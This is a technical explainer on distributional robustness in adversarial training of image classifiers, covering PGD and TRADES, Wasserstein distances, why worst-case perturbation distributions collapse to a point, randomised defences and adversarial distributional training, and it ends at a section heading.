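# Distributional robustness in adversarial training: training on distributions of perturbations and matching the neighbourhoods of clean and adversarial images

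## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and distances between distributions

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each input that increase the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the changed inputs. The usual version keeps only the most damaging changed copy of each input that the search finds. Distributional versions instead use a probability distribution, such as a distribution of changed copies around one image or a shifted version of the whole training set. Whether this helps depends on which distribution a method uses and how its designers measured the result.

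Most of the experiments test image classifiers, and the most common dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs very little from one the classifier gets right. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the familiar example of a network that recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise.

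A network with weights $\theta$ assigns probabilities $f_\theta(x)$ to the possible classes of an image $x$, whose correct class is $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ is adversarial if its size is within a limit, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, and the most probable class under $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is not $y$. The images $x+\delta$ within this limit form the epsilon-ball around $x$. Size usually means the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Some experiments instead use the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

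Conventionally trained networks have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists one that classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that such a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence and estimated that these images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural photographs of a class. A set that nearly fills the space passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, robustness was lower where these sets had higher dimension, which is consistent with the explanation but does not show that dimension is the cause.

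Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so attacks climb the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, normally the cross-entropy $-\log$ of the probability on the correct class. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill here:

1. Start from a random point in the epsilon-ball around the image.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
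3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: clip any value that has left the ball back to the edge, and keep all values in the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big).$$

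With a radius of 8, a pixel value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the first six steps raise it to 107. The seventh and last step would raise it to 109, so the projection reduces it to 108. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The endpoints, however, lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly orthogonal to each other. This scatter is relevant to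 distributional approaches because a single run of PGD returns one of many almost equally damaging points, and which one depends on the random start.

### Training on the worst point

PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, minimises the loss at the worst point of each ball:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

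where $D$ is the distribution of images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, for each batch of images, the algorithm runs PGD on every image separately, holds the results fixed and updates the weights as though they were ordinary training images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions: the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at the maximising point. Real networks violate the theorem's conditions, since they have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss fell steadily during training all the same.

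This is pointwise adversarial training, with one worst perturbation per image and no interaction between images. With the settings of the pixel example above, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the inner search. At large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

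TRADES, the other pointwise method that later work builds on, starts from this drop in clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the share of images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Reducing one part can increase the other. In a toy example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that reproduces the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

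TRADES therefore gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log (p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree and grows as they separate. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, write the penalty's arguments in this order; Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change of prediction inside the ball, whether or not the clean prediction is correct, so it needs no label. At $\delta = 0$ the two predictions coincide, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient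 is zero. PGD would have no direction to follow from there, so the inner search starts from a little Gaussian noise.

Increasing the weight $\beta$ raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On a mid-sized network (ResNet-18), raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under the same attack. Later methods still reduce clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

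### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so any measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues note. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how loose this bound can be in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Warning signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack that never uses gradients beating one that does, and random sampling finding adversarial examples where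 PGD finds none.

Gradient masking can arise from the scale of a network's raw class scores. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model that still classified 79.67% of test images correctly under an attack using cross-entropy. Other attacks reduced this to about 40%.

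AutoAttack, now the standard test of adversarial robustness, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten points. Comparing the attacks can also help diagnose gradient masking. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the PGD versions had missed, as one would expect without masking.

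RobustBench reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues and 53.08% for TRADES, which was tested at a marginally smaller radius. Both scores are slightly lower than those under 20-step PGD. As of April 2026, the top entry, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, scored 73.71%. Another entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, so AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network with random components, but this figure comes from a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models and is not comparable with the others. These results show that a better attack can easily erase a one-point gain under plain PGD, which is the typical size of a claimed improvement.

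### Couplings and Wasserstein distances

To move from points to distributions one needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions over a space with a distance $d$, such as images with the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ norm. A coupling $\gamma$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(u, v)$ in which $u$ on its own follows $P$ and $v$ on its own follows $Q$. One can read it as a removal plan that specifies how much of the mass at $u$ goes to $v$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

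$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\big[d(u,v)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

$W_\infty$ replaces the average with the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves that carry no mass:

$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_\gamma\, \operatorname{ess\,sup}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\, d(u,v).$$

Suppose all the mass of $P$ sits at 0, and $Q$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. The only possible plan leaves half the mass where it is and moves the other half a distance of 1. The average distance is 0.5, so $W_1 = 0.5$. The average squared distance is also 0.5, and its root gives $W_2 \approx 0.71$. The longest move is 1, so $W_\infty = 1$. If only one hundredth of the mass moves, $W_1$ falls to 0.01 and $W_2$ to 0.1, but $W_\infty$ is still 1. Unlike a limit on $W_\infty$, a limit on $W_1$ therefore allows a few long moves if most of the mass stays put.

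When both distributions have several points, the choice of plan matters as well. Let $P$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and $Q$ half at 1 and half at 2. One plan shifts everything by 1; another leaves the mass at 1 alone and carries the mass at 0 all the way to 2. Both cost 1 on average, so $W_1$ is indifferent between them. Squared distances average 1 under the shift and 2 under the long haul, so $W_2$ selects the shift, as does $W_\infty$. (Papers differ on the root. Bui and colleagues, for instance, work with the least average cost itself, and a budget of the same size can therefore mean different things in different papers.)

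KL divergence, unlike the Wasserstein distance $W_p$, takes no account of how far apart locations are, because it compares probabilities at the same location. Suppose all of $P$ is at 0 and all of $Q$ is at some point $s > 0$. At 0, $P$ has probability 1 and $Q$ has probability 0, so the sum contains $1 \cdot \log(1/0)$ and the divergence is infinite, whether $s$ is a millionth or a million. Every $W_p$ between the two equals $s$. An image and its adversarial example are such a pair of point masses, which is the main reason methods that compare clouds of images use Wasserstein distances. TRADES can use KL divergence because it applies it to the network's class probabilities. These are defined over the same ten classes for every image, and the final layer gives each class a probability above zero, so the divergence stays finite.

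### What "distributional" can refer to

Papers use "distributional" for at least three different objects, and the classifier's output is a distribution too.

| Distribution | One draw from it | What a method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud around one image | A slightly changed copy of that image | Trains on draws from the cloud, or compares it with another cloud |
| Batch | One of the images in a training step | Compares the clean batch with the perturbed batch |
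| Data distribution | Any image with its label | Trains on the worst distribution near the data |
| Classifier output | A class | Compares predictions, as in TRADES |

A local distribution is a distribution of perturbed images around one image. It becomes an adversarial distribution when a method shapes it to make the expected loss high. The method must also keep the distribution spread out. Otherwise, an adversary free to choose any distribution in the ball can maximise the expected loss by putting all the mass on the single worst point, which reduces the method to PGD training.

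In a batch, the points are different images, and a coupling pairs clean images with perturbed ones. The optimal coupling need not pair each perturbed image with its own original, so the perturbations depend on one another, which they never do in pointwise training.

In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (WDRO), the adversary may choose any distribution of images and labels within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data, and the classifier minimises its expected loss under the worst choice. An equivalent dual form penalises the adversary, with weight $\lambda$, for the distance it moves probability mass. With a $W_1$ budget of 8/255, the adversary could leave nine images in ten untouched and move the tenth by 80/255, far outside the usual ball of radius 8/255. With a $W_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and fixed labels, no image can move further than 8/255, and the problem reduces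 to the pointwise one. Robustness within a Wasserstein ball of a given radius can therefore be a weaker or stronger statement about an individual image, depending on the order $p$ of the distance $W_p$.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, apply the Wasserstein distance to single images instead of distributions over images. They treat an image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions, scaled to sum to 1, and let the attacker move brightness between pixels. The distance replaces the $L_\infty$ ball as the threat model, the rule for which changes to an image count as small. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, since all the brightness travels only one pixel, but individual pixel values may change completely. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in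 $L_\infty$, but brightness may have to move across half the image.

PGD can still be used, with a new projection step. The exact projection is too slow to repeat inside an attack, so Wong and colleagues add an entropy term and solve the projection approximately with a variant of the Sinkhorn iteration, a fast method for computing couplings. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the same attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on clean images.

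## Why the worst distribution around one image collapses to a single point

An adversary attacking a fixed classifier can do no more damage by choosing a distribution of perturbations in the epsilon-ball than by choosing a single perturbation.

### Expected loss is linear in the distribution

Fix the weights of the network and one image $x$ with label $y$, and write $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss at $x+\delta$. The ball is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous, so some perturbation $\delta^*$ has the highest loss in the ball. Now let $p$ be any distribution over the ball. Every draw from $p$ has a loss of at most $\ell(\delta^*)$, so the average over draws cannot exceed $\ell(\delta^*)$ either. The distribution with all its mass at $\delta^*$ reaches this bound. Therefore

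$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\,[\ell(\delta)] \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\delta).$$

The worst distribution collapses to a single point because expected loss is linear in $p$. If an adversary mixes two distributions half and half, the mixture's expected loss is halfway between their expected losses. A linear function on a set of distributions takes its maximum at a corner of the set, and the corners here are the point masses. Suppose only three perturbations are available, with losses of 0.2, 2.0 and 2.1. An even split between the last two has an expected loss of 2.05, and the adversary can raise this to 2.1 by always choosing the third.

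*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) states the inequality and concludes that, without a further term, its method becomes ordinary adversarial training. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) adds that a distribution is optimal if and only if all its mass lies on points of maximal loss. If several perturbations tie for the maximal loss, a distribution spread over them is also optimal, but the objective doesn't favour it over a single point. Near-ties seem to be common, since the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at scattered points with almost equal losses. An adversary can therefore spread its mass over many points and do almost as much damage, but the objective needs a further term to favour this.

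### The same problem as WDRO with a limit on the longest move

The adversary chooses a local distribution $p_i$ for each of the $N$ training images. Weighting each $p_i$ by $1/N$ and keeping the labels gives a single distribution $Q$ of labelled images, which is the training data $P_N$ with no mass moved further than $\epsilon$. Conversely, if a coupling of $P_N$ and $Q$ moves no mass further than $\epsilon$ and changes no label, the mass that leaves image $i$ forms a distribution inside the ball around that image.

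Such a coupling exists exactly when $W_\infty(P_N, Q) \le \epsilon$, provided that the distance between examples with different labels counts as infinite. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) both rely on this fact about $W_\infty$. Applying the collapse to each image separately then gives

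$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P_N,Q)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \;=\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

The left side is the inner problem of WDRO with a $W_\infty$ ball and fixed labels, and the right side is the inner problem of pointwise adversarial training.

For a continuous data distribution, the proof must also show that the worst point can be chosen as a measurable function of the image, so that the shifted distribution is well defined. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, prove that such a choice exists when the loss is continuously differentiable. Pydi and Jog show that for some irregular classifiers, the set of images that an adversary can push into a given class is not Borel measurable, so the usual risk under attack is not well defined. They also compare three adversaries,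 each at least as strong as the one before. The first moves each image to a single point, the second moves each image at random, and the third chooses any distribution within a $W_\infty$ ball. Pydi and Jog give conditions under which all three are equally strong.

Meunier and colleagues define the same ball using a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to $\epsilon$ that keep the label unchanged, and infinite for all others. The total cost of a plan is then either zero or infinite, so every finite budget allows the same set of distributions. The adversary therefore can't move one image less in order to move another further than $\epsilon$.

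Without the entropy term, Dong and colleagues' objective is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, because by the equation above, choosing a local distribution for every image is the same as choosing a new data distribution within a $W_\infty$ ball. This refutes, for that objective, their claim that the method is "essentially different" because it looks for a distribution around each input and does not model changes in the data distribution. With the entropy term, the objective is a regularised form of the same problem. In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues (2023) reach this regularised form by starting from WDRO and adding the entropy of the coupling. For $W_\infty$, they derive a separate local distribution around each image.

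The claim is fair if it refers only to WDRO with $W_1$ or $W_2$, where images share a budget. That problem is at least as hard for the classifier as the pointwise one at the same radius because, as *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) explains, moving every image to its worst point produces a distribution inside the Wasserstein ball.

### Adding an entropy term

The most direct way to prevent the collapse is to reward the adversary for spreading its mass. The entropy $H(p) = -\int p\log p$ is largest for the uniform distribution and falls without limit as a density narrows to a point. With a temperature $\tau > 0$ as its weight, the inner problem becomes

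$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[\ell(\delta)] + \tau H(p).$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(\delta) = \frac{e^{\ell(\delta)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} e^{\ell(\delta)/\tau}\,d\delta .$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ell(\delta) = \tau\log p^*(\delta) + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this for the loss in the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell] + \tau H(p) = \tau\log Z + \tau\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\log p^* - \log p\big] = \tau\log Z - \tau D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

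The divergence is zero at $p = p^*$ and positive everywhere else, so $p^*$ is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is $\tau\log Z$. Distributions of this exponential form are called Gibbs distributions. The local distribution of Phan and colleagues has this form, with a penalty for changed predictions, like the one in TRADES, added to the loss.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the mass concentrates on the points of highest loss and $\tau\log Z$ approaches the maximum loss, so training is pointwise again. As $\tau$ grows, differences in loss matter less and $p^*$ approaches uniform noise on the ball. $\tau\log Z$ is then hard to interpret because it includes $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ball's volume. Meunier and colleagues avoid this by penalising the KL divergence from a reference distribution. If the reference is uniform, the maximiser is still $p^*$, and the value falls smoothly from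 the maximum loss to the average loss as $\tau$ rises.

For the three perturbations with losses 0.2, 2.0 and 2.1, sums replace the integrals:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 2.0 | Weight on 2.1 | Expected loss | Value, with KL penalty from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | about 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.92 | 1.72 |
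| very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The expected loss falls as the temperature rises, so the entropy term weakens the adversary, and any benefit must come from what the classifier learns. The gradient of $\tau\log Z$ with respect to the classifier's weights is the loss gradient averaged over $p^*$, whereas pointwise training uses only the gradient at the worst perturbation. At $\tau = 0.1$, the perturbation with loss 2.0 contributes 27% of the update. Pointwise training does not use this perturbation until it becomes the worst one, which may happen as soon as an update lowers the loss of the current worst perturbation from 2.1.

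The right temperature depends on the number of dimensions, because entropy adds up over pixel values and the loss does not. Suppose the loss rises by 2 from the centre of an $L_\infty$ ball to its worst corner, linearly and equally along each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At $\tau = 0.01$, the exact Gibbs distribution is nearly uniform and raises the expected loss by only about 0.04. To get nine tenths of the possible increase, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.000065. Temperatures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both sum the entropy over pixel values or both average it.

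Computing $Z$ is also hard, since it is an integral over thousands of dimensions. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw $m$ random points from the ball and average $e^{\ell/\tau}$. For a loss between 0 and $M$ and a choice among $K$ given classifiers, Meunier and colleagues bound the resulting error by a constant times $M e^{M/\tau}\sqrt{\log K/m}$. With $M = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and $m$ would have to be around 480 million times $\log K$ just to cancel it. This is only an upper bound, but estimation is still difficult at low temperatures because a few rare points dominate the integral and random draws seldom hit them. Practical methods instead follow gradients, either to fit a distribution with adjustable parameters or to move a set of samples.

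### Restricting the family or averaging the budget

Another option is to restrict the adversary to certain distributions, such as Gaussians squeezed into the ball. This prevents the collapse only if every distribution in the family is spread out. If the adversary can adjust the widths of the Gaussians, it can shrink them towards zero and come as close as it likes to the worst point. Fixing the widths or capping the density prevents this. Under a density cap of $c$, the adversary does best by spreading its probability evenly over the most damaging region of volume $1/c$. Dong and colleagues assume bounded densities in their convergence argument, but in practice they use trainable Gaussians with an entropy term.

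A budget averaged over images changes the problem in a different way. In the dual form of WDRO, which Phan and colleagues quote from earlier work, the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for moving mass and solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big) - \lambda\, d(x,x')^p$$

for each image. This is again a maximum over points. At a given price the adversary has no reason to spread the mass of one image, although it may split it between tied points to spend the budget exactly. An averaged budget thus lets some images move further than others, but it does not produce a cloud around each image.

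Another reason to use a softer cost is that, with the hard limit, the lowest achievable error can jump when the data barely change, as Kim and Kwon (2026) show in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. They place three equally likely images, one per class, at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, measure distance as the sum of horizontal and vertical movement, and set the radius to 1. The adversary can move all three images to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the third image moves outwards by any amount, it can no longer meet the others and the error drops to 1/3. Kim and Kwon therefore use costs such as $(d/\epsilon)^p$ for a finite $p > 1$. As $p$ grows, the cost tends to zero for moves shorter than $\epsilon$ and to infinity for longer ones.

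### When the classifier also randomises

The collapse argument depends on the adversary knowing the classifier. If the adversary must commit to an attack before knowing the classifier, a distribution can be more effective than a single point. The adversary and the classifier are then players in a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. It is pure if both strategies are deterministic and mixed if they involve chance.

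Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with data on a line. Half of the points are at 0 and belong to class A. Another quarter are at $-1$ and the last quarter at 1, and these belong to class B. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left one predicts B below $-1/2$ and A elsewhere, and the right one predicts B above $1/2$ and A elsewhere. Without an attack, each has an error of 1/4. Under attack, the left classifier's error rises to 1, because the adversary moves the A points to $-1$ and the B points at $-1$ to 0, and the classifier already mislabels the B points at 1. By symmetry, the right classifier's error also rises to 1.

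If the defender instead tosses a coin between the two classifiers for each input, the error under attack falls to 3/4. The adversary can still move every B point to 0, where both classifiers answer A, but an A point moved to $-1$ fools only the left classifier, and one moved to 1 fools only the right one. If the adversary always moves the A points to 1, a defender who knows this can switch to the left classifier and reduce the error to 1/2. If the adversary tosses a coin between $-1$ and 1, the error stays at 3/4 however the defender chooses between the two classifiers. When both players randomise in this way, neither can gain by changing strategy.

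The general theorem of Meunier and colleagues covers losses that are bounded and upper semicontinuous, which includes the plain error rate of a continuous network. If the defender may use any distribution over classifiers and the adversary any distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball, the order of play does not affect the value of the game:

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell] \;=\; \max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell].$$

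Here $\mu$ is the distribution over classifiers. An optimal adversarial $Q$ always exists. Even when no $\mu$ is optimal, there are choices of $\mu$ arbitrarily close to optimal, so the game always has approximate mixed equilibria.

Even so, a best response to a known $\mu$ can be a single point for each image. Once $\mu$ is fixed, the expected loss over classifiers is an ordinary function of the input, so the collapse argument still applies. In the example, always moving the A points to 1 achieves 3/4 against the coin-tossing defender. The adversary needs to randomise only so that the defender cannot exploit its choice, and it does not need a smooth cloud to do this. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that an optimal randomised attack on a finite set of classifiers can consist of a bounded number of deterministic attacks, though finding it is NP-hard. An attacker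 who can inspect a finished deterministic network moves second and needs only one point, so the equilibrium theorem gives no reason to train such a network on clouds.

How much randomisation helps the defender depends on which classifiers are available. In the example on the line, a classifier that always answers A has an error of 1/2 under any attack, which is lower than the coin toss's error. The adversary can guarantee the same 1/2 by moving everything to 0, so both players have deterministic optimal strategies when this classifier is available. Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium always exists for two classes when the defender may use any decision region.

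With more classes, randomisation can help even if every classifier is available. Place three equally likely images of different classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and let the adversary move each by up to 1. Any two can meet at the midpoint of their shared side, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must favour one class at each midpoint. At most one class can win at both of its midpoints, so the error under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that guesses evenly between the two candidates at each midpoint has an error of only 1/2. To guarantee this 1/2 without knowing the classifier, the adversary must randomise too, by sending half of each image's mass to each of its midpoints. (Kim and Kwon state that the classifier must also randomise in their own three-class example, but a rule that answers class 1 wherever the first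 image can reach attains the same 2/3.)

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove the stronger result that, for two classes, no pure equilibrium exists when the adversary incurs a small penalty for each move. With this penalty, the adversary moves only images that it can push across the decision boundary. This leaves a strip beside the boundary with no images from one class, so the classifier's best reply is to relabel the strip. Relabelling shifts the boundary, and the attack is no longer optimal. Pinot and colleagues also prove that mixing any deterministic classifier with the best reply to its attack, with enough weight on the original, strictly lowers the penalised risk. Without the penalty, a trivial pure equilibrium can exist, in which the adversary moves every point towards the boundary and the boundary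 does not move. The result is therefore consistent with that of Pydi and Jog, whose adversary incurs no penalty.

The experiments are less encouraging than the theory. Pinot and colleagues combined a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a second network trained normally on adversarial examples against the first. They reported 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for PGD training alone. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) found that the attack was flawed because it averaged the two networks' raw class scores, although the defence mixes their predictions. Averaging probabilities instead reduced the mixture's robust accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) independently broke the defence, as *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes, and showed more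 generally that PGD-based attacks can overstate the robustness of such mixtures.

Meunier and colleagues trained every network in their mixture on attacks against the whole mixture. With ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the mixture beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point, at the same clean accuracy. They tested it with a version of PGD adapted to randomised classifiers, so the result is more credible than the 55%. But they kept the better of two runs for each setting, and training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the computation needed to find an equilibrium by limiting both players to a finite list of existing attacks and defences, so that linear programming can solve the game. The solution holds only against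 the listed attacks.

A defender can also remove the randomness after training. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws a classifier's random choices in advance, fixes them and takes a majority vote. With high probability, the vote's loss under attack is closely related to the randomised classifier's, and the number of draws only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The vote is itself a fixed classifier, so the worst attack on it is again a single point for each image.

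## Learning a distribution of perturbations for each image

Adversarial distributional training (ADT), proposed by Dong and colleagues, trains a deterministic classifier on a distribution of perturbations around each image. The Gibbs distribution that solves the entropy-regularised problem exactly takes too much computation, so ADT uses gradient ascent to search for the best distribution within a family that is easy to sample from.

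Training on a distribution of perturbations is meant to avoid the overfitting to one attack that occurs in FGSM training. Dong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD. They expected a spread-out distribution to also cover the adversarial examples that other attacks find.

### A Gaussian squeezed into the ball

For each pixel value $j$ of an image, the main version of ADT learns a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$. It draws a perturbation by adding Gaussian noise to the mean and squeezing the result into the ball:

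$$\delta_j = \epsilon\,\tanh(m_j + s_j r_j), \qquad r_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Tanh maps every number to a value between $-1$ and 1, so every sample stays inside the ball and ADT needs no projection step. With a radius of 8 brightness steps, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a draw of $r_j = 0$ changes the pixel value by 6.1 steps, $r_j = 1$ changes it by 7.2 steps, and $r_j = -2$ leaves it unchanged.

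Keeping the noise $r$ separate from the parameters is called the reparameterisation trick. Once $r$ is drawn, the loss is a differentiable function of $m$ and $s$, and backpropagation gives its gradient. Averaging this gradient over several draws estimates the gradient of the expected loss.

The entropy is the average of $-\log p(\delta)$, which the change-of-variables rule gives exactly for each sample:

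$$-\log p(\delta) = \sum_j \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}r_j^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \log s_j + \log\big(1-\tanh^2(m_j+s_j r_j)\big) + \log\epsilon\Big].$$

The term $\log s_j$ penalises a narrow distribution. The term after it goes to minus infinity as a pixel value approaches the edge of its range, so it penalises concentrating probability there. For a mean of 0, the entropy is highest at a standard deviation of about 0.9, where the samples are close to uniform.

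One training step goes as follows:

1. Initialise $m$ and $s$ for every image in the batch.
2. Draw five noise vectors per image and average the gradients of the loss plus $\tau$ times the entropy estimate, with $\tau = 0.01$.
3. Move $m$ and $s$ uphill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven ascent steps.
5. Hold the distributions fixed and update the classifier's weights to lower the expected loss under them.

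For step 3, Dong and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with both of its averaging constants set to zero, so each update is a fixed step of 0.3 in the direction of the gradient's sign, much like a PGD step. Seven steps can move a mean from 0 to 2.1, which the tanh maps to 97% of the radius. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so step 5 uses only the loss gradient.

### Why the two-stage update is legitimate

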